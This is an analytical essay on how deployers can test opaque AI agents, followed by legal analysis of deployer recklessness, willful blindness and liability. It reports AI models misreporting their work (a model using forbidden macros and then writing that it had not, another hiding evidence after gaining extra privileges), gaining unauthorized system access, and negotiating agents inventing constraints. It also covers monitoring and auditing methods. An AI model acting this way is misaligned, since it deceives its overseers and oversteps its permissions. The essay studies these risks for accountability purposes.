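Normal versions of the tool also make many mistakes. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of the tool's statements about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 percent of those naming a person or other entity and 24 percent of those about finer details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the tool named a source the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for broad themes and trust a statement more if it recurs at several nearby points in the text.

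Statements about a model's reasoning are much harder to check than statements about the text, which anybody can check by reading it. In one test, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its reasoning referred to deception, but only at the point where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A manager who saw only one description referring to deception could easily have concluded that Claude had planned to deceive.

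### Whether the tools help investigators

Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an automated investigator had to work out what the motive was. The investigator succeeded in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3 percent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

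Karvonen and colleagues got a more discouraging result for behavior that nobody had planted. They showed an AI system a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The system could use one of three interpretability tools, including the natural language autoencoder, up to five times. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The results were similar with predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

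The descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they explicitly identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit changed the behavior. The models studied were much smaller than those behind the leading commercial agents, so the tools might do better on larger models. Still, a deployer's problems will usually look more like these natural cases than like a motive planted by researchers.

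Researchers are making the tools more accurate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training that rewards true statements about the text and penalizes false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but using these rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the source text from an activation, then had a separate model answer questions about it. Their method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best alternative, and details up to 9.3 points more often. Both methods improve accuracy about what the model has read, which does not guarantee accuracy about why it acts.

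The autoencoder is also impractical to run on the whole of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it describes. Investigators have to choose which parts to examine, and they may choose the wrong ones.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Some monitors that Anthropic runs in production are now based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with seven colleagues in December 2025, describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

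### Outside audits

An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to present a model favorably, but the value of an audit depends on what the auditor can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of an internal risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the review relied solely on that report, so METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but could not check the evidence itself.

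Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Shortly before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Auditors with such access can look for problems that the developer missed or left out.

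A small company can read published audits for free. It could also hire someone to test its own agent, but the tester would normally have no more access to the agent than the company does.

### Logs from real use

Logs record what an agent did with real customers, including in situations nobody thought to test. The shop could compare every refund its agent promised with its refund policy. But a mistake appears in the log only after it has happened.

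The agent's own account of its work can also be false. In one training exercise, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, which automate steps in a program. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that it used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of the same model exploited a weakness to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence. A deployer should therefore record the agent's actions independently and keep the records where the agent cannot edit them.

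Developers can look for patterns across many customers. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, for instance, describes research on how people use Claude at scale. A deployer usually sees only its own logs, but it may understand them better than the developer would. For example, the developer may have no way to tell that a refund the agent promised was against the shop's policy.

### System cards

Before choosing a model, deployers can read system cards, which are developers' published reports on a model's abilities, test results and known weaknesses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a similar document, has sections on outside testing, cheating and whether the model recognizes evaluations.

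System cards can contain useful warnings. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them access to the internet. AISI reported a separate incident from its own tests the following month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both tendencies.

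Anyone who had read those cards could have known about the tendencies, but not when or where they would cause trouble. A card also describes a model in general, not an agent with a particular company's instructions and tools. A card might warn the shop that a model sometimes breaks rules to finish a task, but the shop's own test can reveal a specific problem, such as the agent inventing a refund policy.

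### Developers and renters

A developer can use all of these methods because it has the model's activations, training data, earlier versions and full written reasoning. Anthropic needed both activations and training data to explain why Claude was answering in Russian.

A small firm that rents an agent through an interface sends in text and gets back text and actions. It cannot run an interpretability tool because it never receives the model's activations. It also has to trust what the developer says about training and repeat its tests whenever the developer updates the model.

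A firm with the expertise can look inside an open model that it runs on its own computers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made autoencoders for several open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released another tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, with an online demonstration on an open model. The firm will still face the same problems of interpretation as Anthropic's researchers.

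The gap between the renter and the developer is much smaller for behavioral tests. The renter can simulate customers, change the agent's instructions and count the results, and it knows its own business better than the developer does.

| Method | What it can show | Who has access | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral evaluations | How often an agent misbehaves in chosen situations, and which changes to the prompt affect this | Anyone who can use the agent | Rare failures, unrealistic tests and models that recognize a test |
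| Written reasoning | Plans and motives that the model puts into words | Developers in full; renters sometimes only a summary | The model may leave out what matters |
| Interpretability tools | Themes and suspicions that the model does not express | Developers, and anyone running an open model with suitable tools | False descriptions that are hard to check |
| Outside audits | Whether the developer's claims stand up to independent scrutiny | Auditors whom the developer admits; others can read what they publish | Limited access and the developer's control over publication |
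| Logs from real use | What the agent actually did, including in unforeseen situations | Deployers for their own agents; developers may see patterns across customers | Mistakes appear only afterward, and the agent's own account may be false |
| System cards | Known tendencies and the developer's test results | Anyone, once published | Findings may not carry over to a particular deployment |

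## Does opacity excuse the deployer or count against it?

Opacity makes it harder to prove that a deployer wanted a particular harm or knew about it. It offers much less protection against a finding of recklessness, because people can be aware of a danger they cannot explain. But a deployer that knows its agent is opaque is not necessarily aware of any particular danger, so opacity alone does not prove recklessness. Legal scholars disagree about how much opacity should count for or against the deployer.

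### The argument that opacity protects the deployer

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) describes a hypothetical trading system built from neural networks. Its designer tells it to make a profit and gives it share prices, news feeds and a Twitter account. The system learns to place orders and quickly withdraw some of them, and to retweet news articles before and after it trades. One day the price of a share collapses within seconds, the system makes money, and investors sue for market manipulation. The designer answers that he never told it to use Twitter that way and has no idea what the retweets contribute.

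Some manipulation claims require proof that the defendant's purpose was to move the price. With ordinary software, a court can look for that purpose in the program's instructions. Bathaee discusses the first criminal conviction for spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. The programmer testified that the trader, Coscia, had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". A neural network contains no such instruction. Its designer could have forbidden spoofing, but Bathaee thinks failing to do so would usually be negligent at most.

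He sees a similar problem when a case depends on someone's reasons. Suppose a bank uses an opaque system to value houses and publishes the results as its opinion. Investors who think the values are wrong may have to show that the bank did not believe its own opinion, or that it left out something important about how it reached the values. If nobody can tell how the system weighed floor area, the investors cannot show that it gave floor area too little weight.

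An article published on the legal commentary site Mondaq in 2025 applies this reasoning to criminal law. In its example, a small trading firm tells its agent to obey securities law, but the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before Congress explicitly banned spoofing in 2010. The agent treats spoofing as legal and does a lot of it. Nobody at the firm knowingly spoofed, and according to the article, the people involved were negligent at worst, which is not enough for a conviction. Such difficulties would probably deter all but the most aggressive prosecutors, according to the article.

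The more an agent delegates, the harder it may be to find a guilty person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes agents that hire people through online labor platforms. A user could give an agent a lawful goal and a credit card, and the agent could pay several strangers to run errands that together amount to a crime. Each stranger might know only about their own errand. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behavior their makers could not foresee.

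In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request is too general to show that he knew about the copying. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts look for evidence of human fault in how the agent operates, including the goals it pursues, how it predicts outcomes and what safeguards it has. If a manager tells a sales agent to maximize revenue and removes the filter that blocks false claims, a jury can learn something about the manager from those two decisions, even if nobody can explain why the agent made a particular claim.

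These arguments are strongest for offenses that require purpose and weaker for recklessness, which depends on what the defendant was aware of. Marjorie Knoller could not explain why her dog attacked, but she had seen and heard enough to know that it might. Likewise, even if Bathaee's designer did not understand his system's strategy, he could notice that it was canceling thousands of orders a day. Bathaee accepts this point, writing that a trader may be willfully blind if he suspects spoofing because of frequent cancellations and then fails to monitor or limit the system.

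### Replacing mental states with standards of conduct

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would avoid much of this problem by asking whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI system acted reasonably, where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor. They point out that the law already uses this standard elsewhere. A court decides what a party to a contract intended by asking how a reasonable person would have understood the contract, and a negligent driver is liable however good his intentions were.

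Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that the usual case for subjective standards, which require proof of a guilty mind, does not apply to an AI system. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This rule protects careless speakers, but without it people might be afraid to criticize the powerful. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), when it required proof that a person prosecuted for making threats had some awareness of how others would take them. An AI system has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not make it censor itself.

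They also argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. If a newspaper would be liable for a reporter's careless falsehood about a private citizen, it should not escape liability by having a language model write the story.

Both arguments work well for civil claims such as defamation and copyright, the two areas Ayres and Balkin discuss in detail, but less well for crimes that carry prison sentences. The defendant in a criminal case is a person or a company, not the AI system, and people can fear prison. A hospital manager who could go to jail for an oversight that a reasonable person could make might refuse to use an agent that would catch dangerous drug interactions. Equal treatment also doesn't require a negligence standard for crimes that depend on knowledge, because a manager who carelessly fails to notice a human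 clerk's fraud is not normally guilty of fraud herself.

Legislatures could still create crimes that require a less culpable mental state. The article on Mondaq mentions negligence and gross negligence, and cites a precedent in US food and drug law, under which corporate officers can be convicted of misdemeanors without a guilty mind. Krook proposes strict liability for users when a risk is common knowledge, and separate offenses for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards.

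### The argument that opacity counts against the deployer

Bathaee thinks opacity defeats existing tests of intent, but he does not want deployers to benefit from this. He proposes a sliding scale based on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. The ordinary tests apply to a transparent system that people supervise. If an opaque system runs unsupervised, the only question is whether deploying it was reasonable, and a deployer who acted unreasonably is liable even for harm it could not foresee. In cases that depend on someone's reasons, he would presume that a person who relied on an opaque system had no adequate justification unless that person proved otherwise. These are mainly proposals to reform civil law, not descriptions of what prosecutors can do today.

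Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that existing criminal law can go further, and they focus on the decision to deploy. Developers, and often deployers, know that agents may behave unpredictably, so releasing a powerful one in a high-risk field without adequate safeguards may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the exact harm.

They support this with two experiments. In the first, they gave agents a goal and then made one step after another fail. The agents hardly ever repeated a failed command and usually tried something else. In the second, two agents negotiated a software license in 100 sessions. One had instructions to keep the cost down and the other to maximize revenue. The agents reached a deal every time but regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

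The second result is more useful to a prosecutor because it is much more specific than a finding that agents are unpredictable. A company that reads it and then sends an agent to negotiate with suppliers has learned that such agents may lie about a budget. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the experiments took place in controlled environments and do not represent all AI systems. Claude Code, an AI agent, also built and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance.

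They conclude that such evidence makes it harder for deployers to deny that they were aware of the risk. They are right about proof, but recklessness still requires that the particular defendant was aware. A published experiment shows what a travel agent in Ohio could have known, and a jury may infer that she did know if the finding was famous or her supplier sent it to her. If she had never heard of it, she was at most negligent.

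Gervais and Nay also suggest that courts may find willful blindness when a deployer deliberately declines to investigate how an opaque system behaves under stress, even though tests are available. Current doctrine is narrower, because the deployer must already suspect a particular fact. A company that skips a stress test to save money may have no such suspicion.

Cofone also challenges the excuse in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, where he distinguishes three sources of opacity. Some systems are so complex that even their engineers cannot fully explain them. Others are understandable to a statistician but not to the people they affect. And sometimes an organization keeps information secret. He notes that engineers can describe the data, the error rates and the tests even for the most complex systems.

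His main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the tool's predictions. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times out of ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. For years the company resisted disclosing how the tool worked, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents.

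Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the reversal rate that nine in ten of all denials were wrong. But a manager who saw that rate would have had a specific reason to suspect that the tool was denying care that patients were entitled to, even without knowing how it made its predictions. Cofone is writing about disclosure, not criminal intent, but his example shows a weakness in the opacity defense, because a company can have a system's results on file even when patients and courts can't tell how the system works.

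### From "it is opaque" to "it may do this"

Suppose a prosecutor argues that a company was reckless because it knew its agent was opaque. The argument has several steps:

1. The company knew that nobody could explain why the agent acted as it did.
2. It therefore knew that the agent might behave unpredictably.
3. It therefore knew that the agent might do the particular thing that caused the harm.
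4. That risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and the company took it anyway.

The step from 1 to 2 is weaker than it looks. Doctors do not fully understand how general anesthetics make people unconscious, but an anesthetist can predict quite well what a given dose will do. Opacity does remove one source of reassurance, since the company cannot inspect the agent's reasoning to confirm that it will behave well in untested situations.

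The step from 2 to 3 is the most problematic. "It might do something unexpected" applies to every possible harm, so it doesn't identify any particular one. The Singapore judges who acquitted Adili made a similar point about the prosecutor's phrase "something illegal". A company that lets an agent schedule meetings knows in this loose sense that the agent is unpredictable, but nobody there may have ever considered that it could threaten an employee.

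More specific information can fill this gap. It may come from a test, a complaint, a developer's warning or sometimes the task itself. If a company rewards an agent for every subscription it sells and lets it describe the product however it likes, the company can easily foresee from the task alone that the agent might exaggerate. The company has much less reason to expect the same agent to delete the customer database.

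A company can reach step 3 and still not be reckless. Nearly everyone who uses a language model knows it may say something false, and many have good reasons to use it anyway. Opacity matters again when a court asks whether the risk was justified. If a company cannot check an agent's reasoning, it has more reason to limit the agent's powers or have a person approve important actions.

### Ten harms in a million tasks

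Some deployers know that harm will occur but not when. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, and a company gives it a million tasks. The company should expect ten harmful acts. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act is 1 − 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 99.995 percent, although the chance that any particular task goes wrong is only 0.001 percent.

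Whether this is the practical certainty that the Model Penal Code requires depends on how a court describes the company's conduct. If the court treats the whole deployment as the conduct and harm to somebody as the result, the company knows that the result will occur, but it clearly does not if the conduct is a single task. The Code's definition does not specify which description to use.

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes individualized knowledge, awareness that an act will almost certainly harm a particular person, from statistical knowledge, awareness that an activity or a long series of acts will very probably harm someone. A builder who starts a huge construction project may be sure that accidents will injure some workers. Simons argues that the builder is usually not especially culpable for going ahead, while someone who knows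 that his next act will almost certainly kill a specific person usually is. In his view, knowingly taking many small risks does not amount to the more serious kind of knowledge just because the risks add up.

If near-certainty of harming someone counted as knowledge, a company could become guilty just by growing. A firm that gives an agent 1,000 tasks might have about a 1 percent chance of causing any harm, so it would lack knowledge. A firm that gives the same agent a million tasks would have it, even if both took identical precautions and exposed each customer to the same risk. The American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law avoids this result for intentional torts by limiting knowledge of harm to cases with a particular victim or a small group of potential victims in one area.

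The distinction is harder to apply when one act creates all the risk. Someone who drops a glass from a roof onto a crowd can know that it will hit someone without knowing whom. A deployer might also release an agent to a million people by pressing one button. Most deployments are still more like the construction project than the falling glass, because the agent performs its tasks over weeks or months, each customer may benefit from it, and the deployer can switch it off when something goes wrong. It would be different if the deployer knew the agent would email the same ten customers' medical records to strangers at noon tomorrow.

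Statistical knowledge still matters for recklessness. A company that expects ten harms cannot claim that it was unaware of the risk, so the question is whether the risk was justified. Suppose the agent replaces clerks who made the same harmful mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. The agent would reduce the expected number of harms from 100 to ten, which is a strong reason to use it. Now suppose that each harmful act is a fatal overdose, and the company refuses to pay $20,000 for a filter that would prevent nine of the ten. A jury could easily call that reckless. If the harm is a mildly confusing email, the company probably acted neither knowingly nor recklessly.

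Real deployers rarely know the failure rate this precisely. A deployer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. A company that runs only 3,000 tests and sees no failures may still sincerely believe that the harm will never happen, and that belief counts in its favor.

The near certainty of harm also depends on the tasks being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that a supplier changes its invoice format, and that the agent makes 100 harmful mistakes if this happens and none otherwise. The expected number of harms is still ten, but there is a 90 percent chance of no harm. An average failure rate alone therefore doesn't show that a deployer was practically certain harm would occur.

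### Four deployers

Suppose four travel agencies use the same AI agent to sell package holidays. At each agency, it tells some customers they can cancel for a full refund when they can't. Assume making a false statement to sell a holiday is a crime if the seller knew it was false, and a lesser crime if the seller was reckless. Nobody at any of the agencies can explain why the agent says this.

One agency tested the agent in 5,000 realistic conversations, including many about cancellations, and found no false promises. Its manager knew that some risk remained but had good reason to think it was small. She did not know that any statement was false, and most courts would not call her reckless. English law is less settled, because the falsity of a statement counts as a circumstance. A German court would probably find that she seriously trusted the agent. Her position would be much worse if she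 had told the testers to avoid questions about refunds because she feared the answers. That would resemble Pentalpha's decision not to tell its lawyer that it had copied a competitor's fryer.

Another agency never tested its agent. Its manager's liability depends largely on what he was thinking. If it never occurred to him that the agent might misstate the refund policy, he was negligent but not reckless under American or English criminal law. If he realized that sales agents sometimes promise too much and launched without a single trial conversation, a jury could find him reckless, because a trial would have taken very little effort. He would still probably not be willfully blind, because he saw a possibility rather than a high probability, and he skipped the test out of haste, not to avoid learning the answer.

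A third agency planned 500 test conversations. In the first 100, the agent made six false promises about refunds. The manager canceled the remaining tests, told the engineers not to write anything down, and launched the agent. Her agency has the weakest defense of the four. She knew about this specific risk, could easily have learned more, and deliberately stopped looking, so she was almost certainly reckless.

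It is less clear that she knew. She had good reason to believe that the agent would sometimes lie about refunds, and she refused to confirm it. But the six lies in 100 conversations suggest only a 6 percent chance that it will lie to any particular customer. If the prosecution has to prove that she knew a particular statement was false, 6 percent is far from a high probability. If it only has to prove that she knew the agent was making such statements to customers, her willful blindness could establish knowledge. The prosecution would have an easier case over an individual sale if a customer had told her about the promise and she had taken his money anyway.

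The last agency has two employees, and its booking software added the agent in an update. The agency can turn the agent on or off but cannot test it or read its conversations, so it has no way to check how the agent behaves. Such cases should be rare, because even an agency that cannot interpret an agent can usually pose as a customer and ask about refunds.

If this travel agency really could not check the AI agent, it did not deliberately avoid the truth, so it was not willfully blind. It could still have been reckless, because a person who cannot measure a risk can often decline to take it. A driver who cannot see through an icy windshield, for example, can stop. If the agency had heard that the AI agent lied about refunds elsewhere, continuing to use it could be reckless. If it had heard nothing, knowing that AI makes mistakes in general would probably not make it reckless to use the agent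 for holiday bookings. The same ignorance would be much harder to justify if the agent controlled an insulin pump.

### A hospital billing agent

The article on Mondaq describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that uses an agent to assign billing codes to treatments and bill the federal government. The agent's instructions are to maximize receipts and not to break the law. After several months, the agent works out that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts assigning codes that inflate the government's payments.

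Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" carry out a scheme to defraud a health-care benefit program. The article concludes that nobody at the hospital did so, because no human knew about the false codes. This is right if the hospital had no warning. Under the statute, a defendant need not know about this particular law, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody meant to defraud.

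The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, a civil statute that covers false bills and other false requests for federal money. The Act defines "knowingly" much more broadly, to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance, and reckless disregard of whether the information is true. Bathaee mentions reckless disregard as a possible basis for liability when someone relies on an opaque system.

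| | Health-care fraud statute | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Mental state | Knowing and willful execution of a scheme to defraud | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard |
| Intent to defraud | Required | Not required |
| Main consequence | Usually up to 10 years in prison | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim |

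The Supreme Court explained the Act's mental states in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Whistleblowers accused the pharmacy operators SuperValu and Safeway of overcharging government health programs, which limited payments to the pharmacies' "usual and customary" prices. The companies reported their full retail prices, although many customers paid discounted prices. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way, whatever the companies believed.

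The Court unanimously rejected this defense. It looked to what the defendants thought when they submitted the claims, not what a reasonable person might have thought or what their lawyers came up with later. People act in deliberate ignorance if they are aware of a substantial risk that their statements are false and intentionally avoid checking. They act recklessly if they are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that their claims are false and submit them anyway. The Court left open whether the Act also covers someone who misses an obvious risk.

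Suppose the hospital's average bill rises 12 percent after the agent takes over, although its patients and treatments have not changed. The finance director suggests that a human coder check a sample, and the chief executive tells him to wait until the end of the year. In a criminal trial, she could say she thought the agent was finding treatments that human coders had forgotten to bill for. That explanation is plausible, and the prosecution would have to disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Under the False Claims Act, the government could win by showing that she probably saw a substantial risk of false bills and chose not to check.

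The agent's opacity would not help her much, because a coder can compare a billing code with the patient's chart even if nobody can explain why the agent chose it. If 2 percent of the bills were inflated, a random sample of 200 would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one. The low error rate would not help her much either. She did not know that any particular bill was false, but 2 percent could well be a substantial risk when bills are so easy to check. Statistical knowledge can therefore be enough for civil liability even when it falls short of the knowledge that criminal law requires.

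The penalties also grow with the number of false bills. If the agent submits 100,000 bills a year and overcharges by $150 on 2 percent of them, the government loses $300,000, and triple damages come to $900,000. The minimum penalty, adjusted for inflation, is more than $13,000 per false claim, so the penalties for 2,000 claims could exceed $26 million, unless a court found that amount unconstitutionally excessive.

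If the hospital had instead checked a random sample every month and found nothing wrong, it would have a good defense under both statutes. The Act does not punish honest mistakes or ordinary negligence, but the hospital would still have to return the overpayments once it discovered them.

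## Should a deployer that chose not to test be treated like one that knew?

A deployer that strongly suspects a particular fault in its agent and refuses to run an easy test can be as blameworthy as one that knows about the fault. Most deployers that skip a test deserve less blame, because they have no such suspicion or a decent reason for not checking. But if the law excuses every deployer that did not know about a fault, companies have an incentive to avoid finding out.

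### The equal-culpability thesis

Courts usually justify the doctrine of willful blindness by claiming that people who deliberately avoid the truth are as blameworthy as people who know it, which legal scholars call the equal-culpability thesis. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, gives the example of a car company's chief executive who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to raise the subject again. His suspicion is correct, and Sarch thinks that insisting he only suspected would not help him in court.

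The thesis depends on a fair comparison. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may know what she is doing and still deserve little blame. A slightly careless accountant may deserve just as little, but nobody should convict him of knowingly assisting a fraud. Sarch therefore compares each willfully ignorant person with someone who did the same thing in the same circumstances and differed only in knowing the truth. For a deployer, that would be a company that had the same agent, customers and profits but had seen the test results.

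Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, doubt that any general comparison between the blame for willful ignorance and the blame for knowledge will hold. They argue that nobody has an adequate theory for measuring blame, and that some willfully ignorant people are probably less blameworthy than those who know, while others may be more so. They suspect that many are less blameworthy because the typical defendant is a drug courier with a small part in somebody else's scheme. They can barely imagine the organizers of such a scheme being ignorant of it.

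With opaque agents, even the person in charge can easily be ignorant. Leniency for having a minor role hardly applies to an executive who chooses the agent, profits from it and could order a test at any time.

Husak and Callender also show that avoiding a test adds nothing to what a person knows. In their example, Smith and Jones have each found a gem and have equally good reasons to think it is a diamond. Smith has no way to test his gem. Jones has a ruby and knows that only a diamond would scratch it, but he doesn't try because he would rather not find out. Jones still has no more evidence than Smith. A deployer that cancels a test likewise doesn't learn what it would have shown. If the law treats that deployer as knowing anyway, the justification has to be that it is as blameworthy as one that knew.

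Husak and Callender argue that a crime requiring knowledge should require actual knowledge unless the legislature changes the statute, even if a defendant who deliberately avoided knowing is equally to blame. An assassin who misses may be as blameworthy as one who hits, but a court cannot convict him of murder, because murder requires a death. This is a strong objection to judges who stretch the word "knowingly" on their own. It has much less force against the False Claims Act, in which Congress expressly included deliberate ignorance.

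### Two pharmacies

Suppose two pharmacies use the same agent to answer questions about combining medicines. At each, an employee tells the owner that the agent seems to be approving a dangerous combination. Each owner could check in an hour by asking the agent test questions, but tells the staff not to look into it. Later, a customer at each pharmacy follows the agent's advice and ends up in the hospital. If they had known about the problem, the owner of Hill Pharmacy would have switched the agent off, while the owner of Lake Pharmacy would have kept it running because it saves him two salaries.

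Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, would treat the owners differently. His main subject is lawyers who avoid asking clients whether they are guilty, but he also describes a "fox", who sets out to do wrong and arranges to stay ignorant as a defense. Luban thinks the fox is as blameworthy as any other willful wrongdoer. For people who prefer not to look, he asks what they would have done if they had known. By that test, the owner of Lake is as blameworthy as somebody who knew, and the owner of Hill is less so.

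Many people probably share this reaction. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) argues that willful ignorance affects blame partly through what observers infer the person would otherwise have done. Observers also infer what the person already believed and what their character is like. This describes how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should.

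Kenneth Simons, whose objection Sarch cites, thinks it is a mistake to blame people for what they would have done. He imagines a driver, Deborah, who keeps to the speed limit on a Sunday outing but would go on driving even if she thought the danger to others was much greater. Her callousness is an ugly trait, but it doesn't make her present driving reckless.

Luban's test can also be too lenient. Perhaps the owner of Hill refused to check because she knew she would feel obliged to give up the savings if the result was bad. It would then be odd to give her credit for her conscience, since it was her reason for not checking. Her refusal also did more damage than the one at Lake, because an hour of testing would have kept Hill's customer out of the hospital but would have changed nothing at Lake.

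This standard is also hard to apply in practice, because any owner can say afterward that she would have stopped had she known. Italy's Court of Cassation similarly asks what a defendant would have done had he been certain of the result, and judges can rarely answer with confidence. A company's records may help if they show how it responded to earlier bad results.

### A duty to look

Sarch accepts the equal-culpability thesis only in part. One of his counterexamples is Patty, who transports a crate for her son and deliberately avoids checking whether it contains anything illegal because she wants to preserve their relationship. She is willfully ignorant, but she seems less blameworthy than a mother who knows what is in the crate.

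Sarch suggests asking whether the person breached a duty of reasonable investigation. The duty arises when someone plans to do something and already believes it carries a substantial and unjustified risk of harm or illegality. It is less demanding when investigating is dangerous or difficult, and it does not arise if the risk is justified. In one example, Laura has to burn down a building to stop a fire spreading toward a town. She may not have to search the building first if she needs the time to warn the authorities.

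On this theory, a person who fails to investigate can show too little regard for those who might get hurt. Sarch would treat only a particularly bad failure as equivalent to knowledge. Both pharmacy owners' failures may well qualify, because each owner had a specific warning about a serious danger and could have checked it in an hour. A deployer that knows its agent is opaque, but has no reason to think it dangerous in the planned use, does not yet have a duty to investigate.

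Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, asks whether the decision to remain ignorant was justified. She thinks lawyers and doctors can be justified in not finding out whether their clients and patients are telling the truth. A company that offers confidential counseling through an agent could similarly have a good reason not to read its users' conversations. But privacy would not justify refusing to test the agent on invented patients, since no real person's secrets are involved.

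### When a weapon user hears of an incident

The rule courts choose will also affect how deployers behave. Sarch warns that if ignorance always excused people, they could deliberately stay ignorant and enjoy the benefits of crime without the punishment.

The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik examines this problem for autonomous weapons in *I Plead Ignorance* (2026). He argues that modern AI is so unpredictable and unintuitive that users can remain ignorant of the danger to civilians even after a weapon has harmed some. His model follows a user's mental state as the user hears of an earlier incident and decides whether to inquire. He concludes that the law gives users a perverse incentive to neglect their duties to monitor their weapons and to review battles afterward.

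An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a colonel uses autonomous drones to destroy rocket launchers.

1. At first, she knows only that such drones sometimes make mistakes. One of them hits a water truck and kills the driver, which she neither intended nor expected.
2. She receives a report of the death that doesn't explain it. The drones may confuse water trucks with launchers, or this one may have had a damaged sensor.
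3. She can have engineers test the drones on images of water trucks, or she can send out another drone the next morning.
4. If the tests show that the drones mistake nearly every water truck for a launcher, she knows what will happen on a road full of water trucks. Sending a drone there anyway would probably satisfy Article 30 of the Rome Statute, because she would be aware that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events.
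5. If she orders no tests, she has only a suspicion. When a second driver dies, she can truthfully say that she did not know it would happen.

The table shows her likely position after the second death.

| What she did after the report | If the crime requires knowledge | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and had it fixed, but a different error killed the driver | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
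| Found the fault and used the drones unchanged | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Tested the drones but could not explain the first death | Probably not guilty | Depends on her precautions and her reasons for continuing |
| Ordered no tests | Probably not guilty, unless the court treats willful blindness as knowledge | Could well be guilty |

Suppose a colonel's drones have a dangerous fault. The drones are just as dangerous if the colonel never checks them as if the colonel finds the fault and deploys them anyway. But if liability depends only on what the colonel knew, not checking gives the colonel more legal protection.

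Ignorance is most useful to someone who plans to continue whatever the tests show. If the colonel would fix any fault she found, she loses little more than time by testing. A rule that requires knowledge therefore gives the most protection to the people Luban would blame most. Conscientious users may still hesitate to test, because a test of an opaque system can be inconclusive, and a prosecutor might later present the result as a warning.

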